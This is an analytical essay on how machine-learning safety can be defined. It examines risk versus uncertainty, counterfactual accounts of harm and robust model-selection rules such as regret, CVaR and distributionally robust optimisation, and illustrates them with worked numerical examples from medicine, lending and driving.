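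The clinic may still have good reason to worry about three errors in 50 patients, but it is not obvious where this worry fits in the definition. Risk is an expected cost, and the expected number of errors per patient is 0.01 however many patients there are. The worry could be included through the costs, because Varshney allows sets of events to have costs, as well as single events. If a clinic can cope with two misdiagnoses but a third would overwhelm its staff, three errors at that clinic have a higher cost than three errors at different clinics, and the expected cost rises with the spread. Nothing changes for an individual patient, because the chance of a wrong diagnosis is 1% in a clinic of any size.

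### How can safety reduce chance?

Varshney's later book, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (independently published in 2022), includes chance in the definition more directly. The draft that Manning put online before deciding not to publish the book describes safety as minimising both aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty.

Machine-learning researchers usually call aleatoric uncertainty irreducible, meaning that more data of the same kind will not reduce it. Vonderhaar and colleagues, who adopt much the same definition of safety, give the usual reason, that nobody can control random events. People can still change the system that produces the outcome, for example by putting a guard over machine A's blade, or act differently on the prediction.

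Suppose a hospital's scanner produces blurry images. Among patients with a certain kind of shadow on the scan, 20% have a tumour, and nothing in the image distinguishes them from the rest. For 1,000 such patients, the model's most accurate option is to label them all healthy, which misses the 200 who have a tumour. Training it on another 100,000 blurry scans would confirm the 20% rate, but the model would still miss those 200 patients.

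The hospital could add a blood test that detects 90% of the tumours and gives a false alarm for 5% of the healthy patients. It would then miss 20 tumours and have 40 false alarms. With the scan alone, the model had to treat the difference between two patients with the same shadow as chance, but the blood test makes much of it predictable. Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric therefore depends on which inputs the developer chooses.

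Or the hospital could keep the model as it is and change what happens next. If doctors call back everyone with the shadow after six weeks, instead of sending them home for good, a wrong prediction will often lead to a short delay rather than an untreated cancer. The model errs as often as before, but fewer of its errors cause serious harm.

For rare harms, reducing the chance of harm also reduces the uncertainty about whether it will occur. If the probability of harm in one use is $p$, the variance of that outcome is $p(1-p)$. Lowering $p$ from 1% to 0.1% lowers the variance from 0.0099 to about 0.001. But the variance is also close to zero when $p$ is close to 1, as in Aven's example of a nearly certain death. "Minimising aleatoric uncertainty" therefore makes sense only as shorthand for making harm less likely or less severe, which the 2016 definition already covers under risk.

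### Type A and Type B

Many machine-learning applications seem not to need these safety considerations. In 2016, Varshney divided applications into Type A, whose predictions can profoundly affect people's lives, and Type B, whose predictions have small consequences and are usually made in very large numbers. Varshney and Alemzadeh extended the division to robots and vehicles in an IBM research report that October.

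| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a bad outcome | Severe, such as death or injury | Milder, such as lost money or poorer service |
| When people feel it | At once or soon | Much later, if at all |
| Data | Perhaps unrepresentative, with few predictions in use | Very large sets for training and testing, with room to experiment |
| Examples | Diagnosis, sentencing, loan approval, medical robots, self-driving cars | News ranking, video compression, advertising, spam filters |

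Varshney divides applications into Type A and Type B by how severe their unwanted outcomes can be. He finds that uncertainty is also greater in Type A applications, although he sees no reason in advance why it should be. A news site, which is Type B, can train on billions of clicks and show some readers an unlikely story to learn whether they read it, whereas a hospital, which is Type A, can't give patients an unlikely diagnosis to see what happens. Varshney concludes that developers of Type B applications can concentrate on minimising risk, but those of Type A applications need further strategies.

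The pattern is plausible as a tendency, but there are exceptions. A new podcast app with 200 users has little at stake and very little data. A national screening programme, where lives depend on the decisions, may collect millions of similar scans with years of follow-up.

Self-driving cars can cause severe harm, and even a great deal of data does not remove the uncertainty. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a fatal crash in 2016, the first known death in more than 130 million miles of automated driving. The car failed to brake for a high, white truck crossing the road under a bright sky. Each of these features is common, but there are so many possible combinations that even a very long record covers few of them. Surgical robots, by contrast, are often trained on simple stitching exercises by skilled surgeons, which may not represent a real operation.

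The IBM report also calls the resignation project Type A. The project's uncertainty fits that type well, as the contract clauses and the Australian employee showed. The severity of its errors fits less well, because an error would usually mean a raise for someone who was going to stay anyway, or no raise for someone who then left.

The 2017 version of the paper drops the two labels and sorts applications into cyber-physical systems (such as surgical robots), decision sciences (such as parole and medical treatment) and data products (such as advertising and spam filtering). It still claims that applications that can do more harm tend to have more uncertainty, and that data products do not typically raise safety issues. Showing someone an advertisement for a badly paid job might eventually leave them worse off, but Varshney and Alemzadeh regard this harm as too delayed and hypothetical to count.

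Christian Kästner, a software-engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, disagrees in a textbook chapter also called *Safety*. He thinks developers are wrong to ignore safety just because their software is unlikely to kill anyone. He considers safety relevant to almost every system that uses machine learning, including social media feeds, which can contribute to poor mental health. His definition of safety covers harm to society as well as death and injury, so the dispute is partly about what counts as harm. It is also about where to look for harm. A feed's ranking model can predict clicks very accurately, and any damage to mental health would come from how people use the feed for hours every day.

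### An accurate model in a dangerous system

Safety engineers object more generally to judging safety by a model's errors. Kästner writes that neither software nor a trained model can be unsafe by itself. Harm arises when the software moves something, such as a car, or when people act on its output, such as a doctor who follows bad advice about a radiation dose.

Kästner borrows an example from Nancy Leveson, an engineer known for her work on accidents in complex systems. A tank holds flammable gas under pressure. Thicker walls make it less likely to burst, but if it does, the pressure may be much higher and the explosion worse. A valve that releases gas when the pressure gets too high can make the tank safe even with thinner walls. Kästner compares improving a model's accuracy to thickening the walls, because it makes mistakes rarer but doesn't limit the damage when one happens.

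*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI, including the lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe illustrates this with predictive policing, in which a model forecasts where crime will occur. Developers may adjust the model's output to make it fair, but officers can still use it to make more arrests in neighbourhoods that they already patrol heavily. Records of those arrests then become training data for the next model.

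Such a loop can make a bad model look accurate. Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but the police have always sent 60% of their patrols to one of them, and officers record only the crime they see. A model trained on these records predicts that 60% of crime will occur in that district. The police send 60% of their patrols there, so 60% of the new records come from it, and the forecast matches those records exactly. Empirical risk minimisation cannot detect the error, because the formula treats $f_{X,Y}$ as fixed, whereas the police change the data by using the model.

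Another lesson is that accidents involve the whole system of machines, people and institutions, so looking for a single faulty part misses much of the explanation. Dobbe's example is the crash with the white truck, which killed the driver of a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida. American accident investigators found that the car's system was not designed to recognise a truck crossing its path, and could not do so. They also found that its design let the driver stop paying attention for long periods and use it in ways the manufacturer had warned against. A better vision model would have addressed only the first of these findings. Dobbe suggests that Tesla could also have restricted the system to situations where its errors would not be dangerous.

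Dobbe also doubts that a single objective can deal with dangerous situations. Training lowers the probability of a bad output, but developers never have to write down what the dangerous situations are or what should happen in them. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell into heavy debt and had to sell their homes or cars. Dobbe argues that the designers should have considered what a false accusation would do to a family, and should have required safeguards such as a proper way to contest it.

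Even an accurate model can cause serious harm, and the same error rate can cause more or less of it depending on how the government uses the model's output. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags only 1% of honest families, and the government uses it on a million of them. It will flag about 10,000. If an official phones each flagged family to ask for a missing document, most of them lose an afternoon, but if the government demands several years of benefits back, some of them lose their homes.

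Much of this agrees with the papers' stated scope. Varshney describes machine-learning systems as components of larger socio-technical systems, and in his definition outcomes come from a system, not a model. Varshney and Alemzadeh allow developers to reduce risk and uncertainty through parts of the system beyond the algorithm. They recommend audits, and software that warns inexperienced users about common mistakes. They also report that accidents with surgical robots often have several causes at once, including broken instruments, the surgeon's actions and the patient's medical history. Both measures in Leveson's example also appear in their work, a boiler's safety valve in the paper and its thicker wall in Varshney's talk.

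The definition can also explain the problem with the thicker wall. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thin-walled tank bursts once in 1,000 years and causes 1 unit of harm, while a thick-walled tank bursts once in 5,000 years and causes 10 units. The expected harm is 0.001 units a year for the thin-walled tank and 0.002 for the thick-walled one, so the more reliable tank carries twice the risk. An engineer would miss this only by counting bursts instead of harm.

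Developers make a similar mistake if they treat $R(h)$ as a measure of safety, because it only measures how predictions differ from labels. The definition instead requires $\mathbb{E}[C(O)]$, where $O$ is what finally happens to people and $C$ measures how bad that is, with zero for anything too mild to be a harm. The outcome $O$ depends on the prediction, the official who reads it, and whether the family can appeal.

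Varshney and the safety engineers differ here. In the Carnegie Council talk, Varshney says that practitioners should try to put society's values into the loss function, so that algorithms can act on them. Dobbe calls it dangerous to rely only on a model's internal workings for safety. Dobbe has the stronger case, and the reason follows from the general definition. Developers can minimise $R(h)$ because they have thousands of past inputs with the right answers attached, but they rarely have as many past outcomes for a whole system of model, officials and families, especially before anyone has used it. Their uncertainty about $\mathbb{E}[C(O)]$ is therefore mostly epistemic, and training the model will not reduce it.

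## When does an unwanted outcome count as harm?

Any outcome too mild to be a harm has a cost of zero in the formula $\mathbb{E}[C(O)]$. Varshney and Alemzadeh say only that a harm's cost must be "sufficiently high in some human sense". That leaves engineers to decide how high the cost must be, whose costs to include, and what to compare the outcome with.

### One large loss or a million small ones

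Suppose the threshold for harm is a loss of 100 units (all the numbers here are invented). If one person loses 1,000 units, the loss counts in full, but if a million people lose 1 unit each, none of it counts, although the total is a thousand times larger.

The threshold separates safety from quality, so dull film recommendations are not a safety matter, however many there are. Developers can still train the recommender to make fewer mistakes, but they need not also reduce epistemic uncertainty, as Varshney concluded for low-stakes (Type B) applications. This makes sense because precautions against uncertainty are expensive, and unusual film recommendations don't need the expert review that a hospital may want for every unusual scan.

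A company could lower its measured risk by replacing a large loss with many smaller ones. If it replaces one loss of 1,000 units with twenty losses of 90, the total rises to 1,800, but the counted harm falls to zero because each loss is too small to count.

The result also depends on what counts as one outcome. An app that imposes a cost of 1 unit a day on its user stays below the threshold each day, but the total is 365 units in a year. Varshney assigns costs to sets of events, so an engineer can add up each user's year before applying the threshold. That seems right, because one person bears the whole loss. Adding up losses by user doesn't change the result when a million people each bear one small loss.

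People's judgements about small losses are hard to reconcile. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argued this with an example discussed in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). Most people would say one early death is worse than any number of moderate headaches. They would also say that exposing five million people to a poisonous gas that gave each a one-in-a-million chance of dying is worse than one death. But hardly anyone would object if five million people with headaches each drove to a pharmacy at the same risk. The headaches then seem worse than the risk, the risk worse than the death, and the death worse than the headaches.

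A threshold set above the severity of a headache avoids this circularity. The headaches then don't count as harm, but the risk still counts as five expected deaths. Anyone who considered only safety would therefore have to tell all five million people to stay at home with their headaches. A threshold can be used to identify the safety problems in a decision, but whoever makes the decision also has to weigh the small drawbacks and benefits that fall below it.

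Beckers and colleagues explain the circle differently. They argue that people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate the risk of a frightening gas, so they aren't comparing the same thing each time. This may well explain the judgements, but it doesn't justify them, since we should expect five people to die in either case. The paper itself cites a warning from the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer: after the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and significantly more people died as a result.

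The paper also suggests a way to protect individuals from large losses without ignoring small ones. An analyst adds up everybody's harm, then adds a penalty if some group, which may be a single person, suffers much more than the average. One person's loss of 1,000 units then counts as worse than a loss of 1 unit for each of a million people if the penalty is 10 million units, but as better if the penalty is 500,000. Someone still has to choose the penalty, as with the threshold.

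### Whose costs count?

Varshney and Alemzadeh studied a model for approving solar panel loans to poor people in rural India. Applicants want approval whether or not they can repay. The lender wants to approve only applicants who will probably repay. Society wants the lender not to discriminate, for example by gender or religion.

Invented costs show how far the first two can diverge.

| What happens | Cost to the lender | Cost to the family |
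|---|---|---|
| Approved, and repays | 0 | 0 |
| Approved, and does not repay | 200 | 40 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 20 | 150 |
| Refused, and would not have repaid | 0 | 110 |

With a threshold of 100, the lender is harmed only when a family fails to repay, and the family is harmed only when the lender refuses the loan. In the last row, the model predicts correctly, but the family is still worse off by more than the threshold. An ordinary loss function would record no loss in that case because it counts only the lender's losses.

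The application form included the applicant's surname, which in that part of India strongly indicates religion and caste. Using it made the model a couple of percentage points more accurate but less fair. Varshney and Alemzadeh consider the more accurate model worse, because they think fairness is what really matters from society's perspective. Leaving out the surname would not guarantee fairness, because other answers on the form may be correlated with caste.

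They suggest limiting the harm to a protected group to at most 5/4 of the harm to everyone else. Varshney had earlier written the limit as a minimum of 4/5, which put no upper limit on how much more harm the protected group could suffer. The later version corrects this, but its formula still adds up the harm in each group without dividing by the group's size. For example, if 100 low-caste applicants suffer an average of 4 units of harm and 900 others suffer an average of 1, the totals are 400 and 900. Their ratio is 0.44, which is within the limit even though the harm per person is four times as high in the protected group.

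Even the repaired limit concerns only the gap between the groups. A lender could meet it by refusing more of the other applicants.

### Estimating severity from accident reports

A loan decision has a handful of outcomes, and researchers can ask people how bad each would be for them, but an operation by a surgical robot can go wrong in too many ways to list. Varshney and Alemzadeh instead used 14 years of reports from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) database of medical device problems to study what caused each kind of incident, how severe it was, and what the surgical team did to recover. A team might restart the robot, continue the operation by hand or postpone it.

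Developers can use such records to decide where safety measures are needed, without having to imagine every possible accident beforehand. If one kind of fault has injured patients and another has only caused short interruptions, they should guard against the kind that injured patients first.

But accident reports can be misleading about severity. Suppose that an instrument breaks in 1,000 operations and injures 50 patients. Hospitals report all the injuries but only 450 of the 950 harmless breakages. Injuries then appear in 10% of the 500 reported breakages, although the true rate is 5%. The reports alone also don't show how often instruments break, because operations that went well leave no report. And the records come from robots that surgeons controlled, so they may miss the failures of a robot that works by itself.

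A report of an injury also does not show whether the patient would have been better off without the robot. She might have suffered the same injury, or a worse one, in an ordinary operation.

### Harm compared with what?

Philosophers have tried to define harm by such comparisons, but they agree so little that one of them, Ben Bradley, called the notion a "Frankensteinian jumble". The question has become more practical since lawmakers took it up. The European Commission's proposal for the AI Act referred to harm more than 25 times, and people the Commission consulted wanted the term defined.

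Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, such as giving no treatment:

$$h = \mathbb{E}\left[\max(0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}})\right].$$

Here $U$ is the person's utility, a number measuring how well off she is. The expectation is needed because nobody can be certain what would have happened. Taking the maximum with zero prevents a benefit to one patient from cancelling a harm to another.

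Their main example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Suppose 1,000 patients receive each treatment, and a patient's response to one treatment is independent of her response to the other and of whether she would recover untreated. Treatment 1 fails in 400 patients, half of whom recover anyway, so 200 die. With Treatment 2, 200 patients also die.

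By the general definition of safety, the two treatments are equally risky, with 0.2 expected deaths per patient. But Richens and colleagues report that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. Their explanation is that treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived without it, while 100 of the 200 patients killed by treatment 2 would have recovered untreated.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a default level of utility, instead of a default action, to define harm. An action harms someone if it leaves her below that level and causes this outcome rather than a better one. In *Quantifying Harm*, they set the default at being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative, which gives different numbers.

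| Out of 1,000 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 200 | 200 |
| Harmed, compared with no treatment | 0 | 100 |
| Harmed, with a cure as the default | 160 | 200 |

Of the 200 patients who die after treatment 1, treatment 2 would have saved 160, so choosing treatment 1 harmed those 160. The other 40 would have died whatever the doctor did. If they receive treatment 2 instead, the definition counts them as harmed, because the drug kills them before the disease can. Beckers and colleagues defend this with the example of a man who has a fatal heart attack a moment before a cannonball hits him. The heart attack killed him, even though he would have died anyway.

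Those 40 patients account for the whole difference between 160 and 200. If a treatment harmed a patient only when some alternative would have saved them, each treatment would harm 160 people, and the definition would no longer explain why doctors prefer treatment 1. Richens and colleagues' explanation is simpler and fits the usual practice of comparing a medicine with a placebo.

Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is no treatment, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody, even though 500 patients die. They think this makes doing nothing preferable to treatment 2. That would be true if doctors only minimised harm, but Richens and colleagues subtract a multiple $\lambda$ of the harm from the expected utility. If survival is worth 1, treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$ and doing nothing scores 0.5. Treatment 2 is therefore better unless $\lambda$ is at least 3, which would mean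 counting a death caused by the doctor as at least three times the value of a survival, in addition to the life lost. Richens and colleagues would also change the default for a doctor whose guidelines require treatment 1, so that withholding it counts as harm.

Both definitions need somebody to choose a default, which they use to distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. A man who decides not to give a friend his golf clubs does not harm the friend, who had no reason to expect them. Beckers and colleagues think that a customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one.

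Whether an outcome counts as harm also depends on which alternatives are considered. In another of their examples, a self-driving car injures its driver, Bob, when it steers into the safety fence to avoid a stationary car. Hitting the car would have injured him more severely. The manufacturer considers only these two options and can argue that hitting the fence was less harmful. Bob says that the car should have alerted him, because he could have steered around the obstacle. The definition cannot settle whether he could have done so, but it identifies this as the point of disagreement.

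Comparing outcomes with every alternative can also lead an analyst to blame the wrong person. Richens and colleagues imagine an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier, but a second sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had tried. Beckers and colleagues' method lets an analyst suppose that the officer attempted the rescue while the second sharpshooter still held his fire. The soldier would then survive, so the officer counts as having harmed him. This conclusion is hard to accept because no rescue attempt could have succeeded.

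Neither definition has a severity threshold. In *Quantifying Harm*, a diner with only $5 in her wallet who leaves a $1 tip harms the waiter by 0.04, on a scale where a $100 tip is worth 1. Varshney's definition has a threshold but no explicit baseline. An engineer could combine the two approaches by first estimating how much worse off the system left someone, then deciding whether the difference is large enough to count as a safety issue.

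The comparison is harder to make with real data. A clinical trial could show that 80% of patients survive with treatment 2 and 50% without it, but it never shows the same patient both treated and untreated. The treatment could therefore have harmed anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. The figure of 10% comes from assuming that patients who would recover untreated are as likely as others to react badly to the drug. A larger trial of the same kind would not narrow that range. Narrowing it requires knowledge of how the disease and the drug work, which Richens and colleagues represent in a causal model.

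They prove that, under mild conditions, any objective based only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will recommend a needlessly harmful action after some change in how actions lead to outcomes, even if developers retrain the system. The theorem doesn't show how common such changes are. They also find, in a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole fitted to trial data, that a dose slightly below the most effective one could cut expected harm by 90% while giving up only 2% of the benefit.

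### Can an advertisement or a chatbot be unsafe?

In 2017 Varshney and Alemzadeh excluded advertising, media recommendation and spam filtering from safety because any serious harm from them would be delayed and hypothetical. The general definition of safety does not exclude harm for either reason.

An unwanted outcome can count as harm even if it is delayed. Lead paint on a toy can damage a child's health slowly, over months of chewing, and a limit on lead is a standard example of a safety rule. Delay doesn't make a harm less severe, though it does make the cause harder to trace.

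A better reason for not counting a harm is that it is hypothetical, because almost any product could hurt someone through a long enough chain of events. But not knowing whether a harm will occur is epistemic uncertainty, which the definition requires engineers to reduce. They need some way to exclude far-fetched harms, such as requiring a plausible route from the product to the injury. The paper's example, an advertisement for a badly paid job, has such a route.

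Suppose that an algorithm shows 1,000 people this advertisement instead of one for a better job, and that ten of them would have got the better job and earned 5,000 units more. The average loss is only 50 units, below a threshold of 100, but each of the ten has lost 5,000. The threshold applies to each person's loss, not to the average, so these losses are harms if the better advertisement is the right default. If the default is no advertisement at all, the algorithm has only failed to benefit them. Whether a refused loan is a harm also depends on the default, and Varshney and Alemzadeh do treat loan refusals as a safety matter. A refused applicant is more likely to lose something than a person shown the worse advertisement, but the two cases differ only in that probability.

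A spam filter can also do serious harm quickly. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge that blocking some emails is worse than blocking others. A blocked email might be a hospital's urgent request to come back for treatment. If the filter blocks one such email in every billion it handles, a service with ten billion emails a day will make ten of these errors daily. Large scale gives developers plenty of data about ordinary mistakes, but it also means that very rare mistakes happen regularly.

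The exclusion is reasonable for a single badly chosen advertisement or film, but much less so for a whole system, such as the social media feeds that Kästner considers a safety matter. Varshney and Alemzadeh's own conclusion fits Kästner's wider view. They write that many of the safety issues in their paper are entering the law, citing the European data-protection rules, which they expected to restrict recommendation systems and social networks as well as credit scoring.

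Chatbots fit the 2017 exclusion even less well. Someone in distress may act on a chatbot's reply within minutes, so the harm can come quickly. As with surgery, the possible conversations are too many to list. Developers who rely on reports of harm will also face the same gaps.

Suppose that parents sue a chatbot company after their son's death, claiming that the chatbot's replies encouraged him to kill himself. If an American judge refuses to dismiss the case at the outset, she has normally decided only that the allegations would support a legal claim if they were true. A settlement usually leaves open whether they are true. A verdict for the parents after a trial would be a finding about what happened to their son, but it would not show how often the chatbot harms its users.

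Experiments can address how often harm occurs, but an average can hide harm, as it did in the drug trial. If researchers pay people to give up a social-media feed for a month and their average mood doesn't change, the feed may have no effect on anyone, or it may make a tenth of its users much unhappier and another tenth much happier. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would need to know which users the feed is likely to hurt and analyze their results separately.

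## How can a model be chosen to lower both risk and uncertainty?

After deciding what counts as harm, a developer still has to choose a model. The general definition of safety requires reducing both risk and epistemic uncertainty. But one model may have lower risk while another has less epistemic uncertainty, and the definition has no rule for weighing one against the other.

Suppose a hospital wants a program to read scans but doesn't know whether its patients will resemble those in the training data (circumstance 1) or be much older and sicker (circumstance 2). Varshney writes such an unknown as $\theta$. The risk of a model $h$ also depends on $\theta$, so it becomes $R(h,\theta)$. $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest risk that any candidate model could reach if the developer knew $\theta$.

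### Four rules and three models

A developer could choose the model with the lowest score on any of these measures:

- expected risk, $\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,R(h,\theta)$, where $p(\theta)$ is the probability of each circumstance;
- worst-case risk, $\max_\theta R(h,\theta)$;
- worst-case regret, $\max_\theta\,(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta))$, where regret is how much worse a model does than the best model for those circumstances;
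- worst-case ratio, $\max_\theta\,R(h,\theta)/R^*(\theta)$.

The table applies them to three models with invented error rates. Every error is equally harmful, and circumstance 1 has a probability of 90%.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in circumstance 1 | 1% | 2% | 4% | |
| Error rate in circumstance 2 | 12% | 5% | 4.5% | |
| Expected risk | 2.1% | 2.3% | 4.05% | A |
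| Worst-case risk | 12% | 5% | 4.5% | C |
| Worst-case regret (points) | 7.5 | 1 | 3 | B |
| Worst-case ratio | 2.7 | 2 | 4 | B |

Model A has the lowest error rate in circumstance 1, at 1%, and model C has the lowest in circumstance 2, at 4.5%. Both regret rules choose model B because its error rate, though not the lowest in either circumstance, is never far above the lowest.

The definition of safety does not determine which model the hospital should choose, because model A has the lowest risk but the hospital would be least uncertain about how model C will perform. C has the narrowest range of possible error rates, from 4% to 4.5%, though a narrow range does not by itself make a model safe.

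The hospital would need to know the odds quite precisely to rely on expected risk. Model A has the lowest expected risk if the probability of circumstance 2 is below 12.5%, B if it is between 12.5% and 80%, and C if it is above 80%. The worst-case rule picks C, which is the model the hospital would choose by expected risk if it were at least 80% sure that the older patients were coming.

The hospital could also find out who its patients will be before it chooses a model. It would then use A or C, whichever suits those patients better, and its expected error rate would be 1.35%. No choice made without that information can achieve a rate that low, and using A alone gives 2.1%.

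The two regret rules can disagree as well. If A's error rate in circumstance 1 were 0.1% instead of 1%, the worst-case ratio would be 20 for B and 40 for C. The ratio rule would then switch to A, while the difference rule would still select B. Ratios become very large when the best achievable risk is close to zero, even if the extra errors are few.

### Is regret a safety reserve?

Varshney compares the difference to an engineer's safety margin and the ratio to a safety factor. The resemblance is only partial, because a safety factor measures spare strength while the ratio measures a shortfall. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice its expected load, but a model with a ratio of 2 makes twice as many errors as the best available model. If the best achievable error rate for the older patients were 40%, a model with an error rate of 41% would have a ratio of only 1.025, but the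 hospital still shouldn't use it.

Comparing each model's worst-case risk with the tolerable risk would be closer to what engineers do. If the hospital can tolerate an error rate of 6%, dividing that by each model's worst-case risk gives a factor of 1.33 for C, 1.2 for B and 0.5 for A, so A fails because its factor is below 1. Varshney and Alemzadeh allow developers to set a limit on regret instead of minimising it, and the same can work for worst-case risk. The hospital could exclude every model above 6% in the worst case and then choose the remaining model with the lowest expected risk, which is B. A limit of 4.8% would lead it to C, and a limit of 15% to A. Someone still has to choose the limit, but people can debate it by discussing how it would affect patients.

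Regret has an advantage over worst-case risk because it leaves out harm that no model could prevent. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows this with a small example. One source always produces the number 0.1. Another produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, so its average is 0.5. The model must estimate the average without knowing which source it will face, and it can only choose 0.3 or 0.6. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the number produced.

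| | Estimate 0.3 | Estimate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with the constant source | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Risk with the random source | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The worst-case rule chooses 0.6, which lowers the risk by 0.03 on the random source but raises it by 0.21 on the constant one. Most of the risk on the random source, 0.25, comes from chance, and no estimate could reduce that part. Subtracting $R^*(\theta)$ removes it and leaves roughly the risk added by not knowing $\theta$. A regret rule therefore targets epistemic uncertainty more directly than a worst-case rule.

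But regret can also lead to a bad choice, as Agarwal and Zhang show with three models. In the first circumstance their risks are 0, 0.5 and slightly more than 0.5. In the second they are 1, 0.9 and 0.4. The regret rule chooses the second model, although the third is almost as good in the first circumstance and far better in the second. This happens because regret in the first circumstance is measured against the first model's risk of 0, even though that model is useless in the second circumstance. If the first model were removed, the regret rule would choose the third.

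### Rare, large losses

Even for one known set of circumstances, a model with a good average loss can still have a few terrible outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst share $\tau$ of cases, such as the worst 5%. Suppose a cautious dosing program causes every patient a loss of 1 unit, while a bold one causes one patient in 100 a loss of 100 units and the rest none. Both have an average loss of 1, but the average among the worst-off 5% of patients is 1 for the cautious program and 20 for the bold one.

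CVaR can also take another form, which Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, use to explain its limits:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\tau(L)=\sup\left\{\mathbb{E}_S[L] \,:\, \frac{dS}{dP}\le \frac{1}{\tau}\right\}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $P$ is the distribution the developer believes in, and $S$ is any reweighting of $P$ that makes no outcome more than $1/\tau$ times as likely. With $\tau$ at 5%, the 1% of patients who lose 100 units can be given a weight of up to 20%, which again gives an average loss of 20 units.

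If the data contain no such patients, however, their estimated share is zero, and multiplying it by 20 has no effect. A record of 200 patients has a 13% chance of including none of them, and the bold program would then seem better than the cautious one. CVaR accounts for bad outcomes that are possible under $P$, but it doesn't help if $P$ misrepresents what can happen.

CVaR gives some protection against a change in the mix of patients. Duchi and Namkoong show in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) that CVaR equals the expected loss of the worst subpopulation of a given size. A developer who sets this size at 5% doesn't need to know which group the clinic's future patients will come from, provided that the group makes up at least 5% of the known population and responds as it did in the data.

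Varshney uses $\theta$ both for training data from the wrong distribution and for the chance in which few patients a small clinic receives. He says that for a handful of patients, the maximum error matters more than the average. CVaR suits the clinic's problem, which is mostly chance, but training data from the wrong distribution calls for a rule that accounts for more than one distribution.

*Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies CVaR to missing knowledge by averaging over the worst of the models that might be true, instead of the worst outcomes under one model. In the example from the start of this reference, machine A causes harm in 1% of uses, and machine B's rate is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. Ordinary CVaR cannot distinguish them for a single use, because each has a 1% chance of causing harm. Averaging over the worse half of the possible rates gives 1% for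 A and 2% for B.

*RACER* (2024), a study of fast autonomous driving, makes a similar point about crashes. A larger penalty for crashing makes a program more careful about chance, but to be careful where data is missing, the program needs a measure of its uncertainty about the results. In both studies, the developer must assign a probability to each possible model. B's owner can't do that without knowing how many machines of each kind the factory made.

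### When no single probability will do

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed maxmin expected utility, a rule for people who can't settle on one probability. The person keeps a set of probability distributions, works out each option's expected utility under each distribution, and chooses the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. *Great Expectations. Part II* describes the rule as a kind of hybrid of expected utility and choosing by the worst outcome.

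Suppose the hospital thinks the probability of circumstance 2 is between 5% and 30%. All three models do worse with older patients, so the least favourable probability for each is 30%. The expected error rates are then 4.3% for A, 2.9% for B and 4.15% for C, so a hospital following the rule would choose B. It would choose A if the range were 5% to 10%, and C if the range were 0% to 100%. *Approximate Models and Robust Decisions* (2014) notes that the rule is the same as ordinary Bayesian choice when the set contains only one distribution.

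Gilboa and Schmeidler developed the rule partly in response to the Ellsberg paradox. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) gives a version with two urns. The first holds 50 red balls and 50 blue ones, and the second holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they choose. Maxmin expected utility explains this preference, since the second urn might contain no balls of the chosen colour.

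People have this preference, but that doesn't make it wise. A Bayesian can point out that someone who picks the colour by tossing a coin has an even chance of winning with either urn. This works because a bet on red wins exactly when a bet on blue loses. The hospital has no pair of models related in this way. If it used A for a randomly chosen half of its patients and C for the rest, the error rates would be 2.5% and 8.25%, which is worse than B in both circumstances.

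Löhr and colleagues combine sets of distributions with CVaR, arguing that neither is enough alone. For each new case, their method builds a set of distributions that fit the training examples most similar to that case. The fewer similar examples there are, the larger the set. The method then chooses the prediction whose worst case over the set is least bad, counting only losses above a threshold. They report that it avoided catastrophic decisions in their experiments and reduced average performance only slightly. However, it judges similarity by features that a neural network has learned, so an unusual patient whose learned features resemble those of ordinary patients would get a small set.

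### Training for the worst distribution

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) applies the same idea to training. The developer specifies a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, and looks for the model with the lowest expected loss under the worst of them. Kuhn and colleagues describe maxmin expected utility as part of DRO's theoretical basis. The ambiguity set often contains every distribution within a chosen distance of the data. If the developer reduces that distance as data accumulate, DRO eventually becomes ordinary risk minimisation, which makes sense if the precaution is meant to cover missing knowledge.

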